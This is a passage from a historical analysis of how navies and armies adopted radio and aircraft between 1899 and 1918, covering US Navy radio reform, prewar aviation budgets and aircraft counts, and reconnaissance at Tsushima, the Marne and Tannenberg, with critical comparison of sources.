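The Bureau of Equipment hoped to win over the fleet with a radio that officers could speak into. In the summer of 1907 the inventor Lee De Forest offered the Bureau a radiotelephone. The Bureau put two on the battleships Connecticut and Virginia and tested them in September, in trials that Howeth calls hasty, incomplete and fairly successful. It then ordered 26 for the fleet about to sail around the world and gave De Forest 40 days to make them.

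De Forest's workers made most of the parts by hand, and his equipment was poorly engineered even when he had more time. The Navy had to send many of the sets to Rio de Janeiro, where the ships' own radio men installed them. Nobody had taught the officers on the bridge how to use them. The Bureau had also failed to ask for a separate frequency, so a ship could not use its telephone and its telegraph at the same time. The transmitter used an electric arc in a gas-filled chamber, and the arc needed constant adjustment to stay steady.

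Accounts differ about Evans's part in this. A newspaper reported in December 1907 that he had insisted on having the telephones. But a petty officer named Bean recalled that as soon as the ships left port Evans had the sets dismantled and their aerials taken down, because the men were playing with them and interfering with the telegraph. Howeth believes Bean and suspects that De Forest planted the newspaper story to help sell shares. Bean's memory cannot be exact, because the ships that received their sets in Rio could not have dismantled them on leaving home. (The fleet sailed on 16 December by the usual account. Howeth gives the 26th, probably by mistake.)

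The battleship Ohio, sailing apart from the fleet for some of the voyage, had permission to experiment. By 12 January 1908 its operators could keep the telephone working for several hours at a time and were using it to broadcast the ship's band. In San Francisco they acquired a phonograph and played records to surprised listeners in one port after another. The device could work with patient attention, but the Ohio's operators had time to spare and no battle orders to send. Howeth thinks the Navy could probably have had a reliable set if it had bought a few, tested them thoroughly and trained people to use them. The telephone's failure strengthened the belief that radio would never be reliable enough for use within a fleet.

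The Navy's specialists could also dismiss a technology too quickly. In 1907 the Navy bought two Danish transmitters that produced a continuous wave, which caused much less interference than spark transmitters did. They reached up to 40 miles in tests that began in September 1908, and the testers decided they were too bulky for ships and took too much skill to operate. The Navy neglected the design for four years, but a later version became its standard transmitter.

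### Building an organisation around the sets

After the radiotelephone failure, the Navy set up its own research laboratory in 1908, in rooms lent by the Bureau of Standards. The physicist Louis Austin ran it, and his only assistant during the first year was Clark, who worked part-time. Naval officers moved between ships and shore every few years, so a small group of civilians gave the work some continuity. The laboratory developed ways to measure how well radio sets performed, and recommended a crystal receiver that replaced five older makes on nearly all ships and shore stations.

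In late 1908 the Atlantic Fleet's signal officer, Lieutenant W. R. Wurtsbaugh, tested the objection that radio would not survive a battle. The Connecticut and Virginia each rigged a wire about 20 feet long, low on the side facing away from the target. These short aerials carried messages up to five miles, and the Connecticut could receive while its guns were firing. With a longer aerial close to its side, the ship could receive at 15 to 20 miles. Wurtsbaugh's report in January 1909 gave fleet commanders good evidence that a protected radio could work over the distances they needed in battle, but four years passed before one of them relied on it.

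Part of the delay came from a gap in the Navy's organisation. In July 1910 the Navy abolished the Bureau of Equipment and made the Bureau of Steam Engineering responsible for supplying radio equipment and the Bureau of Navigation responsible for directing its use. The head of Navigation saw no need for a radio section, so nobody directed the use of radio. When Hooper asked for advanced training in radio, Navigation replied that this branch "will not require the services of officers".

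Interference also remained a serious obstacle. In July 1911 the Bureau of Steam Engineering issued the Navy's first frequency plan, which divided the spectrum into 26 lettered frequencies so that groups of battleships could signal separately. Changing frequency meant moving connections on the transmitter by hand and then readjusting the aerial, which was too slow for war. Clark began work that year on a device that changed frequency with a single dial.

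Little of this work had reached the fleet's commanders by its next trial. *United States Naval Radio Prior to World War I* (Howeth, 1963) describes a gunnery practice in which every flag signal was to be repeated by radio while the ship towing the target tried to jam it. Hooper, sent to observe, listened in the flagship's radio room and found that no ship had followed the instructions. Officers had passed them down to operators who had no authority to act on them. A few ships tried the next day but had little success, because only one division had practised beforehand.

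Howeth dates this practice to the autumn of 1911. Douglas puts it in April 1912, after a separate autumn practice that another officer observed, so Howeth may have merged the two. Howeth also writes that no ship had installed the receiver it was supposed to have on the bridge, whereas Douglas writes that Hooper found radio apparatus on every bridge. If Douglas is right, the ships had the equipment they needed but didn't use it. Even in Howeth's version, the receivers were missing because nobody had followed orders.

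Hooper's report led to the post of fleet radio officer, which he took up on 16 August 1912. The fleet's commander, Rear Admiral Hugo Osterhaus, had not wanted another officer on his staff. He agreed only on condition that Hooper also take charge of tactics and athletics, which included organising boat races and boxing matches.

Hooper started with the operators. He listened for hours and learned to recognise each ship's transmitter by its tone. When an operator broke the rules, Hooper sent that ship's captain a message in the admiral's name, and the operator had to write it down and deliver it. A court martial convicted the first operator who refused to acknowledge such a message. Hooper also had an order posted in every radio room that atmospheric noise would no longer excuse a missed message, and he held competitions with promotions as prizes. At his suggestion, Osterhaus told the captains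 of the main ships to put a young officer in charge of radio and have him learn to operate the set and stand a daily watch. For the first time, each of these ships had an officer with a reason to want radio to succeed.

The Navy created the missing authority on shore because the law changed. From 13 December 1912, Congress required some naval stations to handle commercial messages and charge for them, so somebody had to keep accounts. The Navy appointed Captain William Bullard to the new office of Superintendent of the Naval Radio Service, which was responsible for radio operations on ships as well as on land.

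Osterhaus never let his ships manoeuvre by radio. Rear Admiral Charles Badger, who succeeded him in 1913, relieved Hooper of his athletics and tactics duties, and later directed his battleships by radio alone for a whole day without a failed signal. Within a week, a squall reduced visibility to nothing just after sixteen battleships had got under way for Annapolis. Anchoring again would have risked collisions in the current, so Badger gave his orders by radio. For half an hour the ships followed a narrow dredged channel without seeing one another. The New Jersey could not acknowledge signals, but every ship was in its place when the weather cleared. Badger then ordered the fleet to signal by both radio and flags, and to act on whichever signal arrived first.

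During the occupation of Veracruz the following year, ships and officials in Washington sent many revealing messages in plain language, even though the Navy had issued a secret battle code in 1913. Badger asked the Department to encode at least the important parts. In 1915 the Navy divided its coast into radio districts and placed the radio service under its new Chief of Naval Operations. So when the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the Navy had officers responsible for radio at every level from the individual ship to the Navy Department.

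### Fisher's central direction

The Royal Navy's spark sets had the same basic faults, but its professional head wanted the kind of control that American captains feared. Admiral Sir John Fisher, who became First Sea Lord in October 1904, brought warships home from distant stations and scrapped many of the smaller ones. Fewer, faster ships could protect trade over the same oceans only if somebody knew where an enemy was and could send them there. The Admiralty collected reports by undersea cable and radio, plotted warships' positions on charts in a London war room, and expected to direct scattered squadrons from there.

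Central direction was good at bringing distant ships together. In November 1914 the Admiralty sent two battle cruisers, large, fast ships with heavy guns, to hunt a German squadron in the South Atlantic. They joined other British cruisers on the way and reached the Falkland Islands on 7 December. The next day the British force sank four of the five German cruisers. Cables did at least as much as radio to make this possible, so the episode is better evidence for central direction than for radio.

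Central direction also spread mistakes quickly. On 8 August 1914 the British commander in the Mediterranean was pursuing the German battle cruiser Goeben when London told him, wrongly, that war with Austria-Hungary had begun. He turned away to guard against the Austrian fleet. The correction came about four hours later, and the Goeben reached the Dardanelles on 10 August.

The system was weakest where radio could not reach. Rear Admiral Sir Christopher Cradock, searching for the Germans off Chile, had to send a cruiser into the port of Coronel to collect telegrams. The Admiralty could influence his decisions but did not have enough contact with him to know his situation. Cradock died in battle on 1 November. Two days later the Admiralty ordered a stronger cruiser to join him and told him to keep his force together.

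British operators were not necessarily better than American ones, either. A radioman on the American relay ship off Mexico in 1914 recalled sending 3,800 code groups in just over two hours, or about 31 a minute. The British, French and German operators nearby sent twelve a minute but repeated every group, so they averaged six and would have needed about ten and a half hours to send the same messages. Howeth, who reports the comparison, adds that Hooper had personally supervised these American operators and that they were well above the Navy's usual standard.

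British ships within sight of one another still relied heavily on flags. At the Battle of Dogger Bank in January 1915, damage left the British flagship unable to signal by radio, and the other ships misread its flags and let most of the German force escape. Although the navy's leaders wanted radio, they had not made it a dependable way to direct ships under fire.

### How much each explanation accounts for

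In his 2003 doctoral thesis, *Managing a sea of information*, Timothy Wolters challenges the view that a conservative navy failed to see radio's advantages. He replied directly to Douglas in a later book, in a passage quoted in a review by the military historian Kuehn. Douglas had written that the Navy was not an organisation in which anyone could sponsor an invention that threatened its officers' autonomy. Wolters answers that it was "just that sort of organization", and that it recognised both what radio might do and what it could not yet do.

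Wolters is right that the push for radio came from inside the Navy. Evans, Wurtsbaugh, Hooper and Badger were all serving officers. But their efforts depended heavily on who was in command. Osterhaus could refuse to use radio for manoeuvres without giving a technical reason, and his successor could reverse the policy within months. The story of the reforms comes largely from Hooper's memories. Howeth dedicated his book to Hooper and others who built the system, and Douglas finds Hooper's account self-serving in tone but supported by the record.

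Until about 1908, poor equipment better explains why the Navy kept using flags. Every ship shared roughly one frequency, the large aerials were vulnerable, and nobody had shown that a set would work during gunfire. The Royal Navy also kept relying on flags despite strong support for radio from its leaders, which supports this explanation. But the equipment performed worse than it had to because operators lacked training, and the Navy had no laboratory of its own to improve it until 1908.

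From 1909 the organisation deserves more of the blame. About eleven years passed between the purchase of the first test sets in 1902 and Badger's decision in 1913, and the organisation was probably responsible for two to four of them. The Navy spent about four years not using something its own tests had shown to work, counting from Wurtsbaugh's report of January 1909, or about two counting from the frequency plan of July 1911, which dealt with part of the interference problem. Better transmitters and receivers helped in the meantime, but much of the difference between the failed gunnery practice and Badger's day of radio signals came from drill, discipline and an admiral who wanted the experiment to succeed.

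The captains' wish to be left alone explains only part of the Navy's trouble with radio. It led them to shut off contact with Washington, and it made radio less dependable for everyone else. But shore stations also decayed, though no captain's independence was at stake there. In 1904 the commandant at Mare Island, in California, asked to move his radio station out of a dilapidated pigeon coop. By 1910, according to Douglas, the building had become dangerous to work in. Until 1912 no senior officer was responsible for making radio work across the whole Navy, and that probably did more damage than captains who refused to listen.

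Better organisation did not end commanders' scepticism. Howeth (1963), in *United States Navy Administration of Electronics*, writes that several years after the First World War they still thought little of radio for directing ships, even though the Navy by then had officers, procedures and a central office for it.

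## How rivalry, money and industry set the pace of aviation before 1914

The US Navy had a radio on every ship years before an admiral directed his fleet with one. The US Army's fliers, by contrast, wanted to use aeroplanes but could hardly get any. When the Army accepted the Wrights' machine in August 1909, it was at least as far along as the armies of Europe. By the end of 1911, the US Army had five aeroplanes and six pilots, while manufacturers had delivered 157 aeroplanes to the French army.

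### French engines and prize money

An aeroplane's engine has to lift its own weight, so early designers needed as much power as possible from every kilogram. The Wrights' engine of 1903 produced 12 horsepower and weighed 161 pounds without water, fuel and accessories, which is about six kilograms per horsepower. In 1902 the French engineer Léon Levavasseur set out to build an engine that weighed one kilogram per horsepower, and his first production model weighed 1.25 kilograms per horsepower.

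*Three-dimensional Warfare* (House, 2019) describes how the French War Ministry began secretly funding Levavasseur's work in 1904, after an officer at a government arms factory noticed it. The ministry had already spent 550,000 francs (about $100,000) on Clément Ader's unsuccessful flying machines in the 1890s, twice what the US Army gave Langley. Levavasseur's Antoinette engine powered the aeroplane that Henri Farman flew 30 kilometres across country in October 1908. The British Army's first aeroplane could not fly until it had an Antoinette engine. In 1908 another French company introduced the Gnôme, a rotary engine whose cylinders spun with the propeller and which weighed about one kilogram per horsepower.

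An American had come close to that figure by 1903. *Aero Propulsion and Power Directorate* (Misenko and Strick, 1995) reports that Charles Manly's engine for Langley's aeroplane produced 52.4 horsepower and weighed 125 pounds without cooling water or accessories, or about 1.1 kilograms per horsepower. After Langley's failures that year, the US Army became wary of funding flying machines just before the French ministry resumed funding them.

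Prizes brought money into aviation before armies placed large orders. Louis Blériot won £1,000 for flying across the Channel in July 1909, and a month later aviators from several countries competed at Reims in the first international air meeting. Glenn Curtiss, an American who built engines and aeroplanes, won $5,000 there. The meeting impressed two senior French officers, Colonel Estienne of the artillery and General Pierre Roques of the engineers, and Roques began buying aeroplanes for the army.

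Riley Scott, a former US Army officer, invented a device for aiming bombs and tested it at the Army's flying field in Maryland. He then took it to France, where a donor had offered 150,000 francs in prizes for accurate bombing. In 1913 hearings that the U.S. Air Force has reprinted, Scott told Congress that his winning aeroplane placed 12 of 15 dummy bombs within ten metres of the target from 200 metres up.

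France also had far more licensed pilots than the United States. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Aviation at the Start of the First World War*, France had 339 in 1910, when the United States had 18. In 1912, France had 968 and the United States had 193.

### Aeroplanes in army manoeuvres

In the French army's manoeuvres of September 1910, Roques gave each side four aeroplanes and the umpires two. The crews scouted for the troops and did artillery spotting, watching where shells fell and sending corrections to the guns. In the 1911 manoeuvres, crews could locate an enemy 60 kilometres away. The army found that two-seaters scouted better than single-seaters, and in 1912 it grouped aircraft of the same type into squadrons, which made repairs easier.

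Other governments followed French military aviation closely. In October 1911 Lieutenant Ralph Glyn of Britain's Air Battalion reported that France had between 200 and 220 aeroplanes, and that the Germans now believed aeroplanes had made the French army at least a fifth more efficient. Glyn may have counted orders instead of deliveries, since the French army had ordered 208 aeroplanes by then. Nobody could measure a gain in efficiency either. But House finds that reports of the French manoeuvres and the risk of war over Morocco in 1911 persuaded the German army to take aeroplanes seriously.

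Germany's early exercises went badly. In an August 1912 exercise, one side's aeroplanes never appeared, and the other side had eight engine failures before its fliers got near the enemy. The umpire concluded that the fliers had not proved themselves.

The US Army held its first large trial that same month, in Connecticut, with two Army aeroplanes and one from the New York National Guard. A third Army machine had crashed on the way. Foulois reported the position, strength and composition of the opposing troops after a flight of more than an hour. A few days later he landed to warn his side that both its flanks were in danger, but it retreated without him and the other side captured him. In bad weather the pilots could see nothing from the required minimum height of 2,000 feet, but the Air Force Historical Studies Office records that the aeroplanes gave a decided advantage to whichever side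 had them. The American officers, with three aeroplanes, had reached much the same conclusion as the French had reached two years earlier with ten.

### Germany's airships and France's quarrels

Germany was slow to buy aeroplanes because it had invested in airships. That was a reasonable choice at first, since one of Count Zeppelin's airships flew 350 kilometres in under eight hours in 1907, a year before Farman managed 30 kilometres in an aeroplane. The War Ministry bought that airship in 1909. It had rejected a proposal to buy from the Wrights because of their price, and it decided to wait for private firms to produce an acceptable aeroplane.

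By the end of 1911 the German army had only 30 aeroplanes. General Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, asked for another 112, but the ministry bought 34. House suspects the ministry thought the Zeppelins made more aeroplanes unnecessary. A survey published by the U.S. Naval Institute in December 1912 listed 30 airships for Germany and eight for France.

Moltke kept pressing for more aircraft and demanded at least 324 aeroplanes by April 1914. By the end of 1913 the army had acquired 628, including trainers. Germany could expand so quickly because its manufacturers had already learned from France, some by building French aeroplanes under licence. One company copied the Gnôme engine, and German firms also built an Austrian Daimler engine under licence. The commitment to airships probably delayed Germany by about two years, but a late buyer could save time by copying.

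France, meanwhile, wasted part of its lead. Its artillery wanted steady, short-range aeroplanes for spotting, but the engineers under Roques wanted fast ones that could scout at long range. Roques won control, but in 1912 he left for a field command. His successor, an artilleryman, asked for armoured aeroplanes that were too heavy for the available engines. Production of existing types slowed while manufacturers worked on the problem.

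*Aeroplanes and Dirigibles of War*, a survey from early in the war, nevertheless reports that France added 544 aeroplanes in 1913. That is hard to reconcile with a slowdown unless many were trainers or replacements. France mobilised only 138 aircraft in August 1914.

### Budgets and gifts

The U.S. Naval Institute's survey compared seven countries' spending on aviation in 1912. Its author warned that the figures left out some large sums.

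| Country | Government money ($ million) | Public subscriptions ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 6.4 | 1.0 | 7.4 |
| Russia | 5.0 | unknown | 5.0 |
| Germany | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Britain | 2.1 | unknown | 2.1 |
| Italy | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Japan | 0.6 | unknown | 0.6 |
| United States | 0.14 | none listed | 0.14 |

Private gifts provided a third of Germany's total and about a seventh of France's. In Italy, which had no important aeroplane factory in 1911, a new Aeronautic League raised enough money to give the government 100 aeroplanes, and by late 1912 the owners of about ten factories hoped to profit. A private citizen gave the Royal Navy its first two aeroplanes, and the public was indignant that the government had not bought them. In February 1911 Robert Collier, who owned Collier's magazine, lent the US Army his new Wright aeroplane for a dollar a month.

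Comparisons of later budgets can exaggerate the gap. The National Park Service's *Dayton, Aviation, and the First World War* reports that the French parliament provided $7,400,000 in 1913, and the Centennial of Flight Commission writes that France spent more than 60 times as much as the United States that year. But $7,400,000 is the survey's French total for 1912, gifts included, so the 1913 date is probably wrong. The French government outspent the U.S. government by about 46 to one in 1912, excluding gifts.

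### Counting the aircraft of August 1914

Published counts of the aircraft that each country had when war began differ by more than a factor of five.

| What the count covers | Germany | Russia | France | Britain | Austria-Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All army aircraft | 245 | 244 | 141 | 104 | 48 |
| First-line aircraft, army and navy | 232 | 226 | 120 | 113 | 36 |
| All aircraft, probably army and navy | 256 | 268 | 176 | 208 | — |
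| Aircraft mobilised | 220 | — | 138 | — | — |
| Not stated | 180 | — | 136 | 48 | — |
| Labelled "1914", probably older | 46 | 100 | 260 | 29 | — |

The first two rows come from books that the aviation history blog Airminded compares. First-line aircraft were those ready for war, so that count excludes trainers and machines under repair.

The third row, from Air & Space Forces Magazine, almost certainly includes naval aircraft. Adding Russia's 24 naval aircraft to the army's 244 gives 268, exactly the magazine's figure. Adding Britain's 93 to 104 gives 197, close to the magazine's 208. Nearly half of Britain's aircraft belonged to the navy, so its ranking depends heavily on whether a count includes naval aircraft.

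House gives the numbers mobilised. The figures in the fifth row come from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *World War I Begins*, which does not say what they cover, but they are low, which suggests they count only aircraft ready for the front.

The last row, which the Centennial of Flight Commission prints and the National Park Service partly repeats, cannot describe August 1914, because Germany had acquired hundreds of aeroplanes by then, not 46. The row probably dates from 1912, since its French figure of 260 lies between the 157 delivered by the end of 1911 and the 350 that the U.S. Naval Institute's survey forecast for the end of 1912.

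Secrecy made prewar air fleets harder to count. *Aeroplanes and Dirigibles of War* reports that governments published no official figures in the two years before the war. Airminded's counts understate Germany's investment because they leave out airships, each of which took far more money and labour than an aeroplane.

The totals also say little about how much help an army could expect from its aircraft. Armies wanted aeroplanes mainly to scout for troops and guns, and a large army needed more of them. Dividing the mobilised armies that Airminded lists by the army aircraft in the first row changes the order:

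| Country | Soldiers | Soldiers per aircraft | Rank by aircraft | Rank by ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 162,000 | 1,560 | 4 | 1 |
| Germany | 2,147,000 | 8,760 | 1 | 2 |
| France | 1,800,000 | 12,770 | 3 | 3 |
| Russia | 3,400,000 | 13,930 | 2 | 4 |
| Austria-Hungary | 1,338,000 | 27,880 | 5 | 5 |

Airminded prints 16,900 for France, which would put it behind Russia, but 1,800,000 divided by 141 is about 12,770.

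Britain's huge lead depends on a doubtful figure for the size of its army. Airminded suggests that 162,000 is a misprint or covers only the force that Britain sent to France. It quotes the historian David Edgerton, who put Britain's mobilised army at less than a million and the French and German armies at more than three million each. If Britain had a million soldiers and Germany three million, the ratios would be about 9,600 and 12,200, so Britain would still come first, but not by much.

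### Why the United States fell behind

The US Army trained two pilots in the autumn of 1909, but both soon had to leave flying duty. Lieutenant Frederic Humphreys had to return to the engineers, and Lieutenant Frank Lahm had to return to the cavalry because a regulation limited his time away from it to four years. That left Foulois as the only pilot on duty. In 1910 the Signal Corps, which ran the Army's communications and aircraft, could spare him only $150 for fuel, oil and repairs. It had to take the money from its fund for telephone and telegraph lines, and Foulois paid for other essentials himself.

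The Signal Corps had asked Congress for $200,000 for aeronautics three years in a row and received nothing. One congressman reportedly wondered why the Army was making a fuss about aeroplanes, saying "I thought we already had one". In March 1911 Congress voted $125,000, and the Signal Corps ordered five aeroplanes at about $5,000 each.

Crashes destroyed many of the aircraft the Army bought. Lieutenant George Kelly died in a crash at Fort Sam Houston in Texas in May 1911, and the commanding general banned flying there. Only two of the 18 officers who had volunteered to learn to fly at the fort became pilots before the war. Misenko and Strick report that twelve of the 48 officers assigned to fly had died by 1914.

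Most of the deaths involved "pushers", aeroplanes with the engine behind the crew, where it could break loose in a crash and hit them. The Signal Corps condemned the type in 1914, which left its flying school with five trainers in need of repair. By August the Army had acquired 30 aeroplanes in all. Accidents and condemnations had removed 21, and the first one was in a museum, so eight remained.

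The US Army had only about 100,000 soldiers, so its eight aeroplanes amounted to one per 12,500 soldiers, about the same ratio as in France. But France had 23 squadrons ready for war, and the US Army had one.

The National Park Service also blames a patent dispute between the Wrights and Curtiss for holding back American aviation. The Centennial of Flight Commission adds that other makers often could not afford the Wrights' fees for using their technology. The dispute surely discouraged some firms, but the Army still ordered aeroplanes from both sides in 1911, and one from a manufacturer with a Wright licence.

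A shortage of customers probably did more harm than the patent dispute. The Army bought its 30 aeroplanes at an average rate of one every two months, from several makers. In a 1914 competition for a new scouting aeroplane, twelve companies made offers, two delivered a machine and only Curtiss met all the requirements. In 1915 Orville Wright said he was not seeking European war orders because his engine was too weak. When the United States entered the war in 1917, the government quickly ended the patent dispute by having makers share their patents for a fixed royalty. It could probably have pushed for a settlement earlier if it had wanted aeroplanes urgently.

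### Distance or conservatism

The Centennial of Flight Commission gives two broader reasons for the lag. Americans felt safe from attack, and their military leaders could not imagine the aeroplane as a weapon. The US Army's 1914 field regulations mentioned aeroplanes only for reconnaissance.

That lack of imagination does not explain why the United States fell behind Europe, because European armies also wanted aeroplanes mainly for scouting and artillery spotting. Moltke justified his large programme with those uses. Europe had sceptics too. General Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, allegedly called aeroplanes "interesting toys" in 1913.

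The Signal Corps' control of aviation does not explain much either. Captain Paul Beck, the only officer at the 1913 hearings who wanted a separate aviation corps, complained that "in five years we have done nothing". But Germany also had its aeroplanes under the inspectorate for military communications while it was expanding fastest. Brigadier General George Scriven, who became Chief Signal Officer and opposed a separate corps, asked for $1,000,000 for aviation in the financial year that began in July 1914. The Secretary of War cut this to $300,000, and Congress cut it further to $250,000, a quarter of what the Signal Corps had requested.

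America's distance from its rivals fits the evidence better. Henry Breckinridge, the Assistant Secretary of War, told the hearings that the United States had fallen behind because of its "feeling of security", which he thought somewhat justified. Moltke could point to French aeroplanes across the border, whereas Scriven had to ask congressmen to imagine an enemy fleet sending aircraft to bomb the Panama Canal. When a crisis with Mexico brought a threat closer in 1913, the Army assembled its first squadron in Texas. Mexico, in the middle of a revolution, spent $400,000 on aviation that year, while the United States spent $125,000, according to the National Park Service, though the Service's figure for France that year is doubtful.

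A nearby threat was not enough by itself to make a country adopt aircraft quickly. Austria-Hungary bordered both Russia and Serbia but had the fewest army aircraft of the five European powers, even relative to the size of its army. Britain, though an island, spent about fifteen times as much on aviation as the United States in 1912, but it was within range of German airships and so less safe than the United States.

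Distance also held American aviation back after Americans stopped feeling safe. Years of small orders had left few manufacturers able to build a modern military aeroplane, and more money could not quickly change that. In April 1917, after two and a half years of war in Europe, the US Army's aviation section had about 200 aeroplanes, most of them trainers and nearly all out of date.

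## How combat sped up learning, 1899 to 1918

In peacetime, a fleet or an army could test new equipment in a few exercises a year, and a commander who disliked the results could drop the experiment. In war, forces tested equipment every day against an enemy trying to make it fail. When one side found a use for a new tool, the other looked for a way to stop it, and the first side then had to change the tool or the way it used it. How long this cycle took depended on what had to change. British airmen and gunners agreed on a new signalling code within weeks, but took more than two years to train enough people to use it well.

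### The same radios on land and at sea

When war broke out in South Africa in October 1899, both sides were trying to get radio. The Transvaal, one of the two Boer republics fighting Britain, had ordered six sets from a German firm that August to link the forts around Pretoria. British customs officers seized the sets at Cape Town, according to Griffiths in *The Operational Debut of Military Naval Wireless Telegraphy*.

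The British War Office hired five sets and six operators from Marconi to direct shipping in the crowded ports. When the operators landed on 24 November, the local command asked them to go inland with the army. They put the sets in wagons and began field trials on 22 December. Their bamboo aerial poles cracked, and kites could hold up the aerial wires only when the wind was right at both stations at the same time. Almost daily lightning storms disrupted the receivers, and the ground made a poor earth connection. The sets were out of action for three of the six weeks of trials.

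In February 1900 Marconi told an audience in London that the army had prepared badly. This infuriated the Director of Army Telegraphs, who ordered his men to dismantle three of the army's five radio sets at once, and the other two soon followed. By March the Royal Navy had put all of them on ships blockading the coast between Durban and Delagoa Bay. The ships' tall masts solved the problems with the aerial, salt water solved those with the earth connection, and in April a signal carried 85 kilometres. The ships no longer had to stay within sight of one another to exchange messages, so they could spread out.

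Griffiths thinks this success persuaded the Admiralty to place its large order with Marconi that July, although the 1899 manoeuvres had already given it strong reason to. The army had tried radio in conditions that suited radio badly, and a quarrel ended the trials before anyone could bring better poles. According to Tworek, the army did not start looking into portable sets for trench warfare until mid-1915.

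### Port Arthur and Tsushima

Both fleets had radio in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 and 1905, so each could jam the other's signals. In April 1904 two Japanese cruisers shelled the Russian base at Port Arthur from behind high ground, while the crew of a smaller ship watched where the shells fell and radioed corrections. Russian operators heard the signals and drowned them out with their own spark transmitters, and the bombardment did little damage.

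The following year Russia sent its Baltic Fleet 18,000 miles to the Pacific. Admiral Togo, the Japanese commander, had to find out which of three straits it would take to Vladivostok. Kubata (1980), in *The Battle of Tsushima, 1905*, counts more than 300 watch towers and 70 patrol ships in the search. For days they saw nothing, and Togo's staff grew so anxious that somebody telegraphed Tokyo in his name to say that the Japanese fleet might move.

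The patrol ship Shinano Maru sighted the Russians at 2.45 in the morning on 27 May 1905 and sent its first radio report two hours later. Togo put to sea soon after five. From 6.45 the cruiser Izumi followed the Russian ships and reported their positions, names and even their yellow funnels. By the times Kubata gives, the first report came a little over nine hours before the firing began and Izumi's details about seven, although Kubata writes that Togo knew all this almost ten hours before the battle. Togo still had time to choose his position, while the Russian admiral, Rojestvensky, did not know where the Japanese fleet was until he saw it. By the usual account, Rojestvensky refused an offer from one of his captains to jam the reports with a powerful transmitter.

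Only three of the 38 Russian ships reached Vladivostok. Japanese gunnery contributed more to this than radio did, and the Russian battleships were overloaded and unstable. But without radio, the ship that found the Russians would have had to sail out of sight of them to report it.

Other navies took notice, and the US Atlantic Fleet held a jamming exercise in 1906. By 1912 Admiral Fisher was calling radio "the pith and marrow of war", in a letter that Tworek quotes. Russia had jammed enemy signals and suffered from them, but it did not learn to protect its own. Nine years after Tsushima, its armies were still sending uncoded orders by radio.

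### What Libya could not teach

Italy took aeroplanes to Libya in 1911 for its war with the Ottoman Empire. *A Brief History of Aviation*, a set of lecture slides from OLLI at George Mason University, lists the first flights there for reconnaissance, bombing and photography. Captain Carlo Piazza flew reconnaissance in October. On 1 November, Second Lieutenant Giulio Gavotti dropped four bombs on two enemy-held oases, at a time when states were already arguing about whether aerial bombing was lawful. Piazza took photographs from the air in March 1912. Within about five months, the Italians had tried three of what would be the main uses of aircraft in the First World War.

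But the enemy had no aircraft there, so nobody had to fight to keep flying. Foreign armies also heard little about what the Italians had achieved. At congressional hearings in August 1913, reprinted in the U.S. Air Force's *The Aviation Section 1914-1917*, a congressman asked General Scriven how aeroplanes had done in recent wars. Scriven answered that they had done a little reconnaissance, that the reports were neither full nor satisfactory, and that many of the fliers had not been experts. Breckinridge, the Assistant Secretary of War, thought that information would account for 99 per cent of the aeroplane's value in the immediate future, and he did not expect a great change within 15 or 20 years. His forecast was nearly right for 1914, but by 1918 it had proved badly wrong.

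A British general learned more from an exercise than he could have from the war in Libya. In the manoeuvres of 1912, Lieutenant General Sir James Grierson used a squadron of aeroplanes to locate all of his opponent's troops by nine in the morning, and beat him quickly. In a report quoted by Jordan (2018) in *Learning to Fly*, Grierson argued that an army's first step in war would be "to get rid of the hostile aircraft".

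### The Marne

Both pilots got lost on the first British reconnaissance of the war, on 19 August 1914, and one landed in a field to ask passers-by whether they had seen the Belgian army. Three days later another crew found German troops but no sign of the French who were supposed to be protecting the British flank. The British commander already suspected from other reports that the French had left, and the flight helped convince him to retreat. Jordan finds that in these early days the Germans advanced so fast that headquarters usually knew where they were before the airmen reported it.

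Aircraft mattered more at the end of August. General Alexander von Kluck's First Army, on the outer edge of the German advance, was meant to pass south-west of Paris. On 31 August British airmen saw its columns moving south-east instead, and headquarters included the change in that evening's orders. On 2 September a French crew saw that Kluck had turned still further east and would pass north of the city, which exposed his flank to the troops around Paris. Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts that the intelligence chief of the French Sixth Army, who apparently trusted cavalry more, refused to pass the report on. Other flights and intercepted messages eventually got the report passed on. On 4 September the military commander of Paris, General Joseph Galliéni, sent up nine aircraft to check. The first was back at 10.15, and every crew confirmed the turn. The Allies attacked in force two days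 later and stopped the German advance at the Marne.

Reconnaissance flights gave the French several days' notice at the Marne and enough confirmation to act on. But intercepted messages pointed the same way, and Galliéni could use the information only because there was an army at Paris to send against the open flank. Richard Hallion, a former US Air Force historian, therefore goes too far in concluding that airmen "made the difference" there. German airmen made accurate reports too. They had seen the British moving towards Mons before the first battle there, but Kluck did not hear of it in time. Both sides had useful air reconnaissance, and the difference between them at the Marne was whether the report reached a general who would act on it.

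### Tannenberg

In the same weeks, two Russian armies of about 200,000 men each invaded East Prussia. The German Eighth Army had about 150,000 men, but it had some 40 aircraft to the Russians' two dozen or so. On 18 August, German airmen spotted a gap between the two Russian armies. The Germans moved most of their troops against the southern army, attacked it in strength on 27 August and took more than 90,000 prisoners.

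The Germans were also listening to Russian radio, and around 25 August their stations picked up unencrypted orders from both Russian armies. These showed where a column would be the next day, while airmen could report only where it was that morning. The orders also indicated that the northern army was not hurrying to help the southern one, so the Germans could safely leave only a thin screen in front of it. The Germans had begun moving their troops before they heard the orders, so the intercepts made an existing plan safer.

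Tworek calls the intercepts "critical information", while Hallion treats them as useful scraps that supported what airmen had seen. Each ranks their own subject higher. Hallion quotes the German commander, Paul von Hindenburg, as saying that without airmen there would have been no Tannenberg, but Hindenburg was speaking to an air staff officer. The Germans also learned the basic Russian plan from a document found on a Russian officer's body. Because all three sources agreed, nobody can say what the Germans would have done with only two.

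The evidence is clearer for the losing side. A US Army study after the war concluded that the southern Russian army never had a clear picture of where the Germans were. The army had aircraft it could have sent to find them, but one corps commander explained afterwards that he had been keeping his for "a more important moment".

### Forty minutes over the Aisne

By the winter of 1914 the armies in France had dug in, and most of the important artillery targets were out of the gunners' sight. Spotting from the air could help only if the observer could report to the gunners before they fired the next shell, so it needed both aircraft and radio.

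In September 1910, nearly four years before the war, the aviator Robert Loraine sent "enemy in sight" by radio from an aeroplane over Salisbury Plain, using a 14-pound Marconi transmitter. But Marconi Heritage's *The Wireless War in the Air* reports that when the Royal Flying Corps, the British army's air arm, went to France with 63 aircraft, it had only one airborne transmitter and one ground receiver.

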